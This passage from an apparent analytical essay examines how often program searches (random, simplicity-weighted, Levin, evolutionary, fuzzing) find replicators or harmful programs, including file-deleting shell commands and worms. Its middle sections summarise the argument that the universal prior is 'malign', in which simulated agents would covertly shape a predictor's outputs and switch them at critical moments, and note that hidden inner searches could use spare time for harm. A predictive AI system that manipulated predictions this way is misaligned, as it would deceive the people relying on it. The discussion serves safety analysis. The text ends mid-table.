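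A lower entropy does not help if the search favours the wrong symbols. A search that never used the splitting instruction would have an entropy below 1 and would find no replicators. Frequencies learned at one length worked less well at another, but they still helped considerably. For programs of 30 instructions, frequencies from replicators of that length raised the yield 28-fold, and those from 15-instruction replicators raised it 14-fold. For programs of eight instructions, the gains were about 525-fold with frequencies from the same length and 36-fold with borrowed ones, measured against the density from the full search.

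None of this helps much with finding one exact text. Adami and LaBar calculate that a random typist would produce the first 30 letters of Hamlet's soliloquy once in about 3 × 10^42 tries. Typing letters at their English frequencies improves the odds by a factor of about 46,700, but only to around one in 10^38.

Adami and LaBar learned the Avida frequencies from 58 replicators, which they found by trying a billion programs drawn uniformly at random. A language model learns its proposal distribution from code that people have written, so it gets this kind of information without such a search.

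### Do interacting programs search better?

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computational Life* what looked like a more effective way to find replicators than drawing programs at random. They extended Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, so that programs could overwrite themselves and each other. Programs in the extended language, BFF, are 64 bytes (512 bits) long. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and nearly all the others do nothing.

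Researchers filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs. In each round, they joined the programs end to end in pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split the result back into two. Nothing in the set-up rewarded copying, yet self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of the runs.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and interact. They argued that luck in the starting programs could not explain the takeovers, because replicators took over only 3 of 1,000 soups within the first 128 rounds. Random mutation could not explain them either, since takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off.

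This comparison is incomplete because a soup starts with 131,072 programs but goes through about 2 billion altered ones over 16,000 rounds. It should be compared with a search that draws 2 billion fresh random programs. The team also detected replicators by measuring how well the soup could be compressed, which shows when a replicator has taken over, not when the first one appeared.

In *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, July 2026), the same Google team built a detector for self-replicating programs. It runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the copy that program makes next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations in several parallel chains. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are preserved consistently. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but the team reports that any value above about 20 gives similar results.

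In the interacting soup, the first replicator appeared after 5 million programs on average. Uniform random sampling needed 29 million, about six times as many. Random sampling needed far fewer programs when the byte frequencies were changed. Using the frequencies of the bytes written in the soup shortly before a takeover reduced the number to 1.7 million. A much cruder rule, giving each byte a 50% chance of being an instruction, reduced it to 450,000.

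Knierim and colleagues then brought the number down to 94,000 by adding the byte with value 64 to the favoured group. BFF programs read from one position and write to another, and in this version the program's own bytes set the starting positions. If the two positions are 64 bytes apart, the program writes to the matching place in its neighbour without first having to align the positions.

The interacting soup needed 53 times as many programs as the hand-tuned search, and uniform sampling needed about 310 times as many. Knierim and colleagues give the first ratio as 25, but they divide interactions by programs, and each interaction produces two programs to test.

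Knierim and colleagues also tried a search closer to ordinary mutation, which changes a small fraction of the bytes at each step. With uniform replacements and 1% of bytes changing, it needed 440 million programs, far more than the soup needed. With hand-tuned replacements it needed only 1.9 million, even when 0.5% of the bytes changed. The choice of bytes therefore mattered more than whether the programs interacted, and they no longer regard interaction in BFF as an unusually powerful way to search. Interaction mainly helps spread a replicator once one exists.

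The coin flip is the most worrying of these results for program search in general, because it required only a list of the bytes that are instructions, which anyone can get from the language's manual. Adami and LaBar, by contrast, had to find 58 replicators before they could bias their search.

### The measurements in bits

The table converts the counts from Avida and BFF into bits. "Own frequencies" means the search drew each instruction as often as it occurs in known replicators of the same length.

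| Programs | Length in bits | How the search drew them | One replicator per | Rarity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avida, 8 instructions | 37.6 | all of them | 228 million | 27.8 |
| Avida, 8 instructions | 37.6 | own frequencies | 435,000 | 18.7 |
| Avida, 8 instructions | 37.6 | frequencies from length 15 | 6.3 million | 22.6 |
| Avida, 9 instructions | 42.3 | all of them | 150 million | 27.2 |
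| Avida, 15 instructions | 70.5 | uniformly | 17 million | 24.0 |
| Avida, 15 instructions | 70.5 | own frequencies | 69,000 | 16.1 |
| Avida, 30 instructions | 141 | uniformly | 9.4 million | 23.2 |
| Avida, 30 instructions | 141 | own frequencies | 337,000 | 18.4 |
| Avida, 30 instructions | 141 | frequencies from length 15 | 693,000 | 19.4 |
| Avida, 100 instructions | 470 | uniformly | 18 million | 24.1 |
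| BFF, 64 bytes | 512 | uniformly | 29 million | 24.8 |
| BFF, 64 bytes | 512 | interacting soup | 5 million | 22.3 |
| BFF, 64 bytes | 512 | frequencies from the soup | 1.7 million | 20.7 |
| BFF, 64 bytes | 512 | half instructions | 450,000 | 18.8 |
| BFF, 64 bytes | 512 | half instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 | 16.5 |

Under uniform sampling, rarity stays between 23 and 28 bits while program length ranges from 38 to 512 bits. Using the length of a BFF program as its rarity would overestimate the rarity by 487 bits, a factor of about 10^147.

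The range is narrow partly because of the method, though. A sample of a billion programs is too small to measure behaviours much rarer than 30 bits, because they don't appear in it. A 60-bit behaviour and a 6,000-bit behaviour would both have a count of zero, so neither would be in the table.

### How the language sets the density

Replicators have also appeared in random code in other systems. Koza (1994) reported them in *Spontaneous emergence of self-replicating and evolutionarily self-improving computer programs*, decades before the work on BFF. But how often they appear depends heavily on what is easy to do in the language.

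Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried several languages besides BFF. In one, a variant of Forth, a single instruction copies itself into the neighbouring program, so one byte is enough to make a replicator. A uniformly random program has a 1 in 256 chance of starting with that byte, a rarity of only 8 bits. Replicators took over almost every soup in this language within 1,000 rounds.

SUBLEQ was at the other extreme, with just one instruction. It subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. The shortest replicator the team managed to write in it was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes, but neither version produced a replicator after billions of executions. Replicators planted by hand spread quickly, so the soup itself did not stop replication. If the rest of the program can be anything, the 25-byte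 replicator implies a density of at least 2^-200, and the failed runs suggest less than one in a billion.

Removing a convenient instruction doesn't always remove the behaviour. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used the instruction set of the Z80, a processor common in 1980s home computers. The first replicators in their soups filled all 32 bytes of the program with pairs of instructions, each pair copying two bytes. More compact replicators later took over by using a single instruction that copies a block of memory. When the team removed that instruction and two similar ones, the long replicators still appeared, and programs eventually evolved a compact loop that copies one byte at a time, though this took much longer. In soups where programs gained nothing by solving mathematical tasks, the shift to compact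 replicators was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

A language can even have no replicators at all. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) designed a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update according to the same local rule. It can carry out any computation, but no pattern in it can copy itself in more than a trivial sense. Its computing elements mark the cells they visit and halt when they reach a cell that another element has marked, so they cannot pass information to one another. The density of replicators is zero, however long the programs are. General computing power therefore does not guarantee that a given behaviour is possible, let alone common.

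### From replicators to harmful code

A replicator in Avida or BFF harms nobody. It copies itself into memory that the simulation provides, using instructions that the designers put there, and it cannot leave the simulation. A program that spreads across real computers has to get past their defences. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for a harmful behaviour in ordinary code, so we can only ask when the same reasoning would apply.

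One condition is that the language can express the harmful action in a few symbols, as the shell can for deleting files. Suppose a search runs random texts of 12,000 characters as shell scripts, with access to someone's files, and that an eight-character command deletes them. A shell normally carries out a script line by line, so if the text starts with that command and a line break, the files are gone before the shell reaches the nonsense that follows. Only those nine characters matter, so at 6.58 bits each, the behaviour's information content is at most 59 bits, compared with 79,000 bits for the whole text. The budget of 5 × 10^23 tests from the previous section would produce about 700,000 such scripts, or about 700 if each test took a million operations instead of a thousand.

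The rest of the program must also be unable to interfere with the behaviour. This is nearly true in Avida, where every string of instructions runs, and in BFF, where most bytes do nothing. It is false in many ordinary languages. Python, for example, checks the grammar of a whole file before running any of it, so a misplaced bracket on the last line prevents a destructive command on the first line from running. If each extra character had even a 1% chance of breaking the file, 12,000 characters would add about 174 bits to the rarity of any behaviour, and for random characters the chance is surely much higher. A uniform search over the characters of a long Python program is therefore about as hopeless as the vastness version implies.

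A uniform search would probably not find more complicated harms, even where stray code does no damage. In BFF, the information content of replication is about 5% of the program's length. Slammer was written to be compact, so there is no good reason to expect the same share for it. But even at 5% of Slammer's 3,000 bits, a worm of this kind would have an information content of 150 bits, which is more than the 79 bits the budget covers.

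However, few people searching for useful Python programs would draw characters uniformly. They would normally have the computer assemble whole commands according to Python's grammar, so that nearly every candidate runs. The coin flip in BFF was a mild version of the same idea. In such a search, the grammar check no longer protects against harmful programs, and their rarity depends mainly on how often the search proposes the few commands that do the damage.

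## Search that favours simple programs

The simplest alternative to a uniform search is to propose short programs more often than long ones. Search designers have a good reason to do this, because a short program that fits the data is less likely to have memorised it. The harms considered here are damage a candidate program does while the search runs it, such as deleting files, and false predictions that people act on.

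### Weighting programs by length

Under a simplicity prior, a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^-ℓ. One way to sample from this prior is to flip a coin for each bit and stop when the flips spell out a complete program. Every program has to mark its own end, so that none is the beginning of a longer one, and the weights then add up to at most 1. If one behaviour has a single 10-bit implementation and another has a single 30-bit one, the search proposes the first 2^20, or about a million, times as often.

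A uniform search can also favour simple programs by accident. The toy computer described earlier ignored everything after the first eight bits of a disk-wiping program, so a uniform search proposed a program that wiped the disk with probability 2^-8, the same weight that a simplicity prior gives an eight-bit program. This happens whenever a computer ignores whatever follows the working part of a program, which is nearly true of shell scripts but not of Python files.

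An output's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A row of 1,000 zeros has low complexity, since the Python program print("0"*1000) has only 15 characters, or about 99 bits. A typical sequence of 1,000 coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program for it is roughly 1,000 bits long. Someone typing 0s and 1s at random has the same chance of producing either sequence, 2^-1000. If they typed random programs instead, their chance of producing the zeros would rise to about 2^-99, while their chance of producing the coin flips would still be only about 2^-1000.

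The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, gives each output x the combined weight of all the programs that produce it:

m(x) = Σ over programs p that produce x of 2^(−length of p).

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by keeping the programs that match the data so far and comparing their weights. Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs match. A 6-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 10-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/64 and 1/1,024, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%.

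Under a simplicity prior, a behaviour's probability is at least the weight of the shortest program that produces it, so its information content is at most that program's length. The 79,000 bits of a 300-line program are therefore irrelevant to this kind of search. Deleting someone's files from a shell has an information content of at most 59 bits, which is well within reach of a budget of 2^79 tests. For a worm like Slammer, the only known upper limit is about 3,000 bits. The argument from the vastness of the search space therefore fails for deleting files, but it has not yet been shown to fail for worms.

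Longer programs can raise the probability further. They add little to the probability of a single output, because −log2 m(x) differs from the Kolmogorov complexity of x by at most a constant, a result called the coding theorem that Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s. But many programs with different outputs can show the same behaviour. In Avida, the shortest replicators are 37.6 bits long, yet a uniform search over longer programs found replicators at a rarity of only about 24 bits.

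### What small random machines print

The coding theorem also provides a way to estimate an output's complexity by counting how often random programs print it, since they print simple outputs most often. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) did this with five-state Turing machines in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*.

Two-state machines are few enough to count by hand. In the version used for this work, each entry in a machine's table is an instruction to write a 0 or a 1 and then either halt or move left or right and enter one of the two states. That gives ten options for each of the four entries, or 10,000 machines. Started on a tape of zeros, 3,044 of them halt. If the output is the part of the tape the head visited, 2,000 of those print one symbol, 1,016 print two, 20 print three and 8 print four, so 99% of the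 outputs are one or two symbols long.

This is mostly a preference for short outputs, and the outputs are too short to show much preference for regular ones. Five-state machines print longer strings, but Soler-Toscano and colleagues use the coding theorem to calculate complexities from frequencies, so their estimates can't test whether the theorem describes machines this small. A comparison between different kinds of computer is a better test. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) compares Turing machines with cellular automata and reports a strong correlation between their frequencies of four-symbol strings, so the preference for certain strings doesn't come only from the design of one machine.

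These measurements will be hard to extend to anything like a useful program. Soler-Toscano and colleagues note that exponentially more computing power would lengthen the strings only linearly. The counts also cover only what a machine prints, so they don't measure what a program does to a computer network.

### Levin search

Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever finish. Levin search avoids this problem by limiting how long each program runs and giving shorter programs more time. It needs a task with a checkable answer, such as finding a factor of a number.

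The search runs in phases k = 1, 2, 3, …. In phase k, it runs every program of ℓ ≤ k bits for 2^(k−ℓ) steps and checks any answer the program gives. In phase 5, for example, a five-bit program gets one step, a four-bit program gets two steps and a three-bit program gets four. If no answer passes the check, the search restarts every program in the next phase with twice as much time.

Because the weights 2^-ℓ add up to at most 1, phase k takes at most 2^k steps, and all the phases up to k together take fewer than 2^(k+1). A program of ℓ bits that needs t steps, including the check, finishes in phase ℓ + log2 t, rounded up. The search therefore takes at most about 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps. Adding one bit to the program's length increases this bound as much as doubling its running time does.

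Suppose the shortest program that solves the task has 20 bits and needs 1,000 steps. Since 1,000 is just under 2^10, the program finishes in phase 30, after the search has run at most about 2 billion steps in total. A 10-bit program that needs a million steps would finish in the same phase. The table adds two of the dangerous programs from earlier, assuming they also need 1,000 steps.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps needed | Phase | Most steps taken by the search |
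|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short solution | 20 | 1,000 | 30 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Shorter, slower solution | 10 | 1,000,000 | 30 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Shell line that deletes files | 60 | 1,000 | 70 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Slammer | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,010 | 10^906 |

If one step takes one operation, the budget of 5 × 10^26 operations is enough to complete phase 87. A Levin search over shell commands, with access to someone's files, would therefore delete them by phase 70 unless it solved its task first. This would happen whatever the task was, because the search has to run each candidate before it can check the answer. On an isolated machine, only the program that passes the check matters.

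### Whole worlds inside short programs

A program that passes every check could still be dangerous if people rely on its later predictions. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its programs would try to influence its predictions for their own ends. Mark Xu (2020) explains the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

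Mark Xu imagines a version of Python that deletes every letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is therefore to type each letter of exec ten times and put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them. The same could happen in a more practical search, because favouring short programs also favours shortcuts.

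The argument about the universal prior starts from the fact that the prior ignores running time. A program that simulates a world for a trillion trillion steps has the same weight as a program of equal length that stops immediately.

The next premise is that it takes few bits to describe a world in which life could arise. Mark Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for the starting pattern and 2 for which cell to read and how often, and suggests a total of perhaps 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The figure for the rules comes from programmers who compete to write the shortest code. The figure for the starting pattern, which is enough to specify an 8-by-8 block of cells, is a guess, since nobody knows whether any block that size would ever lead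 to intelligent life.

If intelligent agents evolve in such a world, they may come to control much of it. They may also discover that their physics is simple and infer that their world has a lot of weight in the universal prior. Somebody in another world may be using that prior to make an important decision, which gives the agents a reason to interfere. In one example from *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, people ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Whoever controls the prediction can influence what those people do.

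To interfere, the agents would work out which parts of their world a short program is likely to read, and make those parts match the other world's data. Once their program had gained enough weight, they would change the prediction at an important moment. Mark Xu argues that this switch need not make the program longer, because it results from the agents' own decisions and nobody has to write it into the program.

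The agents matter only if their program is about as short as the best honest one. An honest program that predicts a camera's images might have to describe our universe and then pick out the camera, which takes many bits. Mark Xu guesses that the agents can gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on versions of the prior that favour their own world, and another factor of a thousand by concentrating on important decisions. Together these are worth 30 to 40 bits. The figures are very rough, and even 40 bits would not be enough if the agents' program were hundreds of bits longer than the honest one.

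### Could the agents do it?

Simulating other worlds would take computing power that the agents might prefer to use for something else. Mark Xu answers that the amount needed is fairly fixed while the number of worlds they could influence is large, so some agents might think the simulations worthwhile.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a harder problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Agents inside a program can influence the universal prior, but they can't foresee how anyone will use it, because no program can compute it and so they can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they can't influence those people's predictions, because the approximation would favour fast programs. The agents' own program is very slow, since it simulates a whole world, most of which is irrelevant to the prediction. A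 simulation that contains the agents themselves also runs slower than they do, so by the time it reaches a decision, their chance to influence that decision may have passed.

A commenter replied that agents can manipulate a predictor without a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what makes the government trust an adviser without building a copy of the government. In response, nostalgebraist argued that rough guesses may not be good enough, because the agents are part of the system they are trying to predict and small errors could change the result completely. Neither side has a proof, but the expert's task seems much easier because the expert, unlike the agents, has dealt with the government directly.

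Another objection concerns the bits needed to specify which camera, on which planet and at what time. Christiano replies that an honest program has to specify these too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a more precise comparison by Wei Dai. Each program contains the laws of physics, a universe's starting conditions and a pointer. The honest program describes our universe and points to the people making the prediction, while the agents' program describes the agents' universe and points to one of their simulations of those people. If both universes have the same laws, the two programs could be about the same length.

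Wyeth had rejected the argument, but now thinks the agents may have a small advantage. They care only about worlds with decision makers, so their pointer doesn't have to rule out dust clouds and the insides of stars. Wyeth is unsure whether this saves enough bits to offset those needed to describe the agents' universe. The agents' hypothesis also loses weight as time passes without any interference. Wyeth still doubts that the universal prior is malign in practice.

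The agents also cannot see which part of their world the program prints. They could send signals through many places at once, but most of them would go unread. Defenders of the argument point out that almost none of the ways of reading our universe would pick out one particular camera either. The honest program therefore has a similar handicap, but this does not show that the agents' signals would work.

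Even if agents in different worlds did try to influence the search, they would want different things, and their efforts might cancel out. Mark Xu replies that one simple world could have most of the influence, because a program's weight falls so quickly as its length increases. Alternatively, a hundred groups of equal influence could each act with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely interfere with each other. But the groups can't communicate, so each has to trust that the others will make the same choice. Wyeth lists coordination as an obstacle, because agents in computable worlds may be unable to reason about one another accurately.

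Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem doesn't require the universal prior. A very capable predictor might conclude that it is probably in a simulation and predict whatever it expects the simulators to show it. Matolcsi also thinks none of this probably matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

For a Levin search with a realistic budget, the agents are out of reach. At Mark Xu's lowest figure, 10 bytes, the agents' program has 80 bits. In phase 87, it would run for 2^7, or 128, steps, which is nowhere near enough for life to evolve on a grid. At 16 bytes, or 128 bits, the search would never start the program at all. The malign-prior argument may hold for an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, but that is no reason to expect a search of this kind to find such a program. (Christiano has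 applied a similar argument to neural networks, which don't try programs in order of length.)

### Long running times

This supports part of the objection, made in the discussion under *Computation Hazards*, that accidentally dangerous programs are likely to be short but take very long to run, so practical searches skip them. The objection is convincing for a program that simulates people or a whole world.

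It fails for the other harms described so far. A file-deleting command, a fork bomb and a single copy of Slammer all do their damage soon after they start, and even the replicators in Avida had to copy themselves within a time limit.

A time limit on the trial may also fail to stop everything that a candidate starts. If a program launches a second program or sends a copy to another machine, stopping the first one leaves the other running. The limit also no longer applies once the search ends. Someone might test a learning program for a minute, like the results and then run it for a month with far more data.

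### Penalising slow programs

Instead of a strict time limit, a search can reduce a program's weight according to its running time. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior based on an algorithm called FAST, which shares out time much as Levin search does. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has a weight of

2^-ℓ / t = 2^-(ℓ + log2 t).

Under a speed prior, each doubling of a program's running time counts against it as much as one extra bit of length. Computing the prior still means running a huge number of programs. Running every program for every amount of time is impractical, so *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a version restricted to programs of a fixed length.

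Mark Xu suggests that a speed prior might reduce the influence of simulated agents, since they would need a very long time to evolve, understand their physics and study other worlds. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Suppose a 128-bit program needs 10^30 steps before its agents start making useful predictions. The running time adds 100 bits, bringing the total to 228. For an honest program that needs only 1,000 steps, the running time adds 10 bits, so it has the greater weight only if it is shorter than 218 bits, or about 33 characters. A good predictor of camera images would surely be much longer than that. If such a 128-bit program exists and its agents can do what the argument requires, a speed prior gives weak protection. The fixed budget of a real search protects much better, because the search would never run the program for 10^30 steps.

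A speed prior also does little against harmful programs that are fast. A 59-bit command that deletes files in 1,000 steps receives a penalty of only 10 bits, and gains weight relative to every slower program of the same length.

Mark Xu describes another gap, pointed out by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a second program and use whatever the search finds. Finding a fast second program might take longer than finding any program that works, so the total time could be lower with a slow one. Penalising the total time therefore doesn't guarantee that every part of the solution is fast, and the slower part might use its extra time for something harmful.

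Strict limits on both length and time make a predictor computable. A commenter under Wyeth's post suggested giving equal weight to all programs of a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. Short programs still get more weight, as on the toy computer, because the bits they ignore can take any value. The commenter said that such a predictor would do almost as well as any efficient program within the limits. For a program whose shortest form is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's total extra loss over all its predictions is at most about 1,000 bits.

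Another commenter objected that a bound on the total loss doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. Giving a probability of 1/1,024 to something that then happens adds 10 bits to the loss. The bound therefore allows about 100 such mistakes, and all of them could come when someone is relying on the prediction.

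## Search guided by partial success

The searches described so far make no use of partial success. If a program sorts nine lists out of ten correctly, a Levin search discards it. Most practical searches instead score programs by how nearly they succeed, and make new candidates by altering the ones that scored well. This can reduce the number of tries so much that a behaviour's rarity among random programs is a poor guide to the risk of finding it.

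### The arithmetic of partial credit

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a computer program that searches for a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, each a letter or a space, so there are 27^28, or about 10^40, possible lines of that length. The target's information content is therefore 133 bits, which is 54 bits more than the budget of 2^79 tests can cover.

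Dawkins's program starts with a random line and makes copies of it with occasional errors. It compares each copy with the target, then copies the closest match. According to *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, a critical essay on the book, the program reached the target in 64 generations. If each generation had 100 copies, that would be only 6,400 tries.

Suppose a target has k parts, each with b options. If the test gives credit only for the complete target, a uniform search needs b^k tries on average. If the test gives credit for each part, the search can work on one part at a time and needs about b tries for each, or b × k in total. For Dawkins's line, that is 27 × 28 = 756 tries.

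A search that uses only the total score spends some tries changing characters that are already right. If it changes one random character at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls, it needs about 3,000 tries on average. The chance that the next try hits the target is about 1 in 10^40 at the start and 1 in 756 once 27 characters are right. Here q_i, the probability of a hit on proposal i, starts out negligible and rises.

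A search can also work on all the parts at once. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) imagines a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each, spun once a second. Opening it by blind guessing would take about 10^25 years. If each wheel stops when it shows the right letter, opening the lock takes about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to stop in order from left to right. If they can stop in any order, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half.

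*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) uses the same arithmetic to answer the claim that evolution has not had enough time. Its example has 20,000 genes, each with a 1 in 40 chance of improving in every round. Waiting for all of them to improve in the same round would take 40^20,000 rounds, or about 10^32,041. (The paper gives 10^34,040, apparently a slip.) If each gene keeps its improvement, all of them improve within roughly 400 rounds, and doubling the number of genes adds only about 27 more. The example assumes that every gene can improve independently, so it refutes the argument from large numbers but doesn't show how long any real adaptation took.

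A model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin applies the idea to programs. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) summarises the model as showing that exhaustive search takes time that grows as 2^N, where N is program length in bits, while random changes that build on earlier successes take time that grows between N^2 and N^3. But nobody could run Chaitin's test, because it requires knowing which programs eventually halt.

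### Where the partial credit comes from

Dawkins's example is artificial because the test already contains the target line, so whoever wrote the test could have just printed it. Dawkins acknowledged that natural selection has no such distant goal. A search is useful only when someone can score candidates without already having a solution. For example, someone who doesn't know how to write a sorting program can still score one by counting how many pairs of numbers it puts in the right order.

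If the test doesn't include the target, a higher score may not lead towards a solution. Arthur illustrates this with a puzzle in which a player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed, four changes are enough, each putting a letter in its final place. If every step has to be an English word, one route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. The change from TEAL to TELL puts no new letter in place, so a search that accepted only better matches could get stuck at TEAL. Programs are more like the version with English words, since many changes to a working program break it.

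The search also has to keep what it has found. Suppose 27 letters of Dawkins's line are right, and the computer redraws each letter with 5% probability in each copy. About one copy in four then keeps all 27. If the probability is 50%, only about one copy in 50 million does. Arthur calls the point where this loss cancels the progress an error threshold, and beyond it the search is effectively random.

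### Evolving a learning algorithm

Evolutionary program search applies the same loop to code. It changes a program at random, tests it, and keeps it if it does well. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used this method to look for machine learning algorithms. Each program had three parts, which prepared the memory, made predictions and learned from the correct answers. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations that students typically learn by the end of high school. The list left out derivatives, which programmers normally use to train neural networks.

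The search started with a population of empty programs, generally 100 to 1,000. In each cycle, the computer picked ten programs at random and copied the highest-scoring one. It then usually made a random change to the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest program. A change could add or remove an instruction, alter one of an instruction's inputs, or replace all the instructions in one of the program's three parts. A program's score was the accuracy of its predictions on new examples, so even a slight improvement in prediction raised the score.

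Real and colleagues measured how hard a task was by running a long random search and using its success rate as the density of acceptable programs. On their easiest task, linear regression (predicting a number from a weighted sum of other numbers), about one program in 10^7 did better than a standard hand-written one. That is a rarity of 23 bits, close to that of replicators in Avida. But for this experiment they allowed only the operations that a known solution needs, and fixed the length of each part of the program to match that solution. They say that in the general space, good programs for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10^12, or 40 bits.

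On linear regression, evolution succeeded five times as often per program tested as random search, a small gain compared with Dawkins's example. Each evolutionary run tested 10,000 programs, so only about one run in 200 can have succeeded. The comparison is somewhat biased against evolution because Real and colleagues counted at most one success per run to avoid counting copies of the same program.

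Evolution's advantage over random search grew as acceptable programs became rarer. When the data came from a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, random search found no solutions, but evolution still found some. With only one such network, evolution produced programs that contained the network's numbers. That no longer worked with 100 networks, each with different numbers. Evolution then produced a 14-instruction program that learned the numbers from the examples by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each number in a neural network should change.

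Real and colleagues then gave the search nearly the full list of operations and a more realistic task, telling apart two kinds of object in small photographs. Their runs used 10,000 processes and generally lasted five days. At the speeds they report, such a search could test between 9 × 10^12 and 4 × 10^13 programs, or about 2^43 to 2^45. In 13 of 20 experiments, the program it found beat a simple hand-designed neural network on pairs of object types that the search had not used. After the researchers tuned both, the best program classified 84.1% of the final test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network.

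Real and colleagues attribute evolution's success to the intermediate discoveries, each of which improved the score and became a basis for later changes. The result is evidence that a search can use far fewer than 2^79 tests to find a short program that learns. The researchers had helped the search by choosing the three-part structure, supplying ready-made operations on tables of numbers and designing small, fast tests.

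Researchers have since moved away from purely random changes. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that an automatically discovered learning rule beat existing rules on a standard set of Atari games. The rule was a neural network that the team trained with gradients. Many of the leading searches of 2025 and 2026 that do edit program text use language models to propose the edits.

### Image files from the word "hello"

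Coverage-guided fuzzing, a method security testers use to find bugs, relies on partial success. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a piece of software on randomly altered files, looking for crashes and recording which parts of the software's code run each time. If a file makes the software take a new path through its code, the fuzzer keeps the file and alters it further. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the documentation of a widely used fuzzer, the fuzzer adds these files to its earlier finds without automatically replacing them, so the search can explore several incompatible features of a file format.

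Zalewski (2014), in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*, started a fuzzer with a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it test software that reads JPEG images. The software rejected the file. When a random change made the first byte correct, the software still rejected it but took a slightly different path through its code, so the fuzzer kept the change. The fuzzer found the second byte almost immediately. After several hundred million runs, which took about six hours on an eight-core computer, it produced a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels high.

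Guessing the first two bytes together blindly would take 256^2, or 65,536, tries on average, while finding them one at a time takes about 512. If an image needed thirty particular bytes, blind guessing would take 2^240 tries, far more than several hundred million, which is about 2^28.

Unlike Dawkins's test, the fuzzer contained no description of its target, but the image reader in effect did, because it had to check whether each file followed the JPEG format, and it made many of those checks separately. A search can therefore get partial credit from the software it interacts with, even if nobody designed that software to guide a search. Zalewski adds that the same fuzzer writes valid scripts when it tests a shell, so anyone running such a test should use an isolated machine.

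This kind of feedback favours files that the software can process, whether or not they contain anything sensible. Gutmann (2016) started a fuzzer with a file of encryption keys, and it produced a valid key file in a completely different format, with meaningless contents.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem about search methods that never test the same candidate twice. It shows that any two such methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, where a problem is a list that gives every candidate a score. On that average, evolutionary search is no better than blind search, so someone could argue that it is no more likely to find a dangerous program.

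A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each either passes or fails, so there are eight possible problems. If the search tests A and it passes, four problems remain, and B passes in exactly two of them, so the result for A doesn't help in deciding what to test next. Similarly, if every possible line of 28 characters had its own random score, a line that differed from the best one by a single letter would be no more likely to score well than any other.

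But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible list of scores, and nearly all of those lists have no pattern. For Dawkins's lines, such a list would have 10^40 entries and no shorter description. In practice, the scores come from a test of modest length that someone wrote, and similar candidates often get similar scores. Gyges points out that the theorem would matter only if people chose their problems at random from all possible ones, and gives an example of a pattern from biology. Either of the proteins with which we see red and green would be very unlikely to arise from scratch, but because the two are about 96% similar, evolution can make one by modifying the other.

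Using the theorem as a safety argument assumes that every problem is equally likely, which repeats the mistake of assuming that a search is equally likely to try every program. The argument would also imply that evolutionary search is no better than blind search at finding useful programs, in which case AutoML-Zero would not have worked. The theorem does imply that no search method is best for every problem. For some targets, following higher scores leads the search away from the target, and blind search does better.

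### Targets without intermediate steps

The argument that the search space is too vast still holds if the test gives no credit until a large part of the target is in place. For example, the test for Dawkins's line might reward only complete blocks of letters, with the search guessing at each block until that block is correct.

| Letters that must be right together | Number of blocks | Average number of tries |
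|---|---|---|
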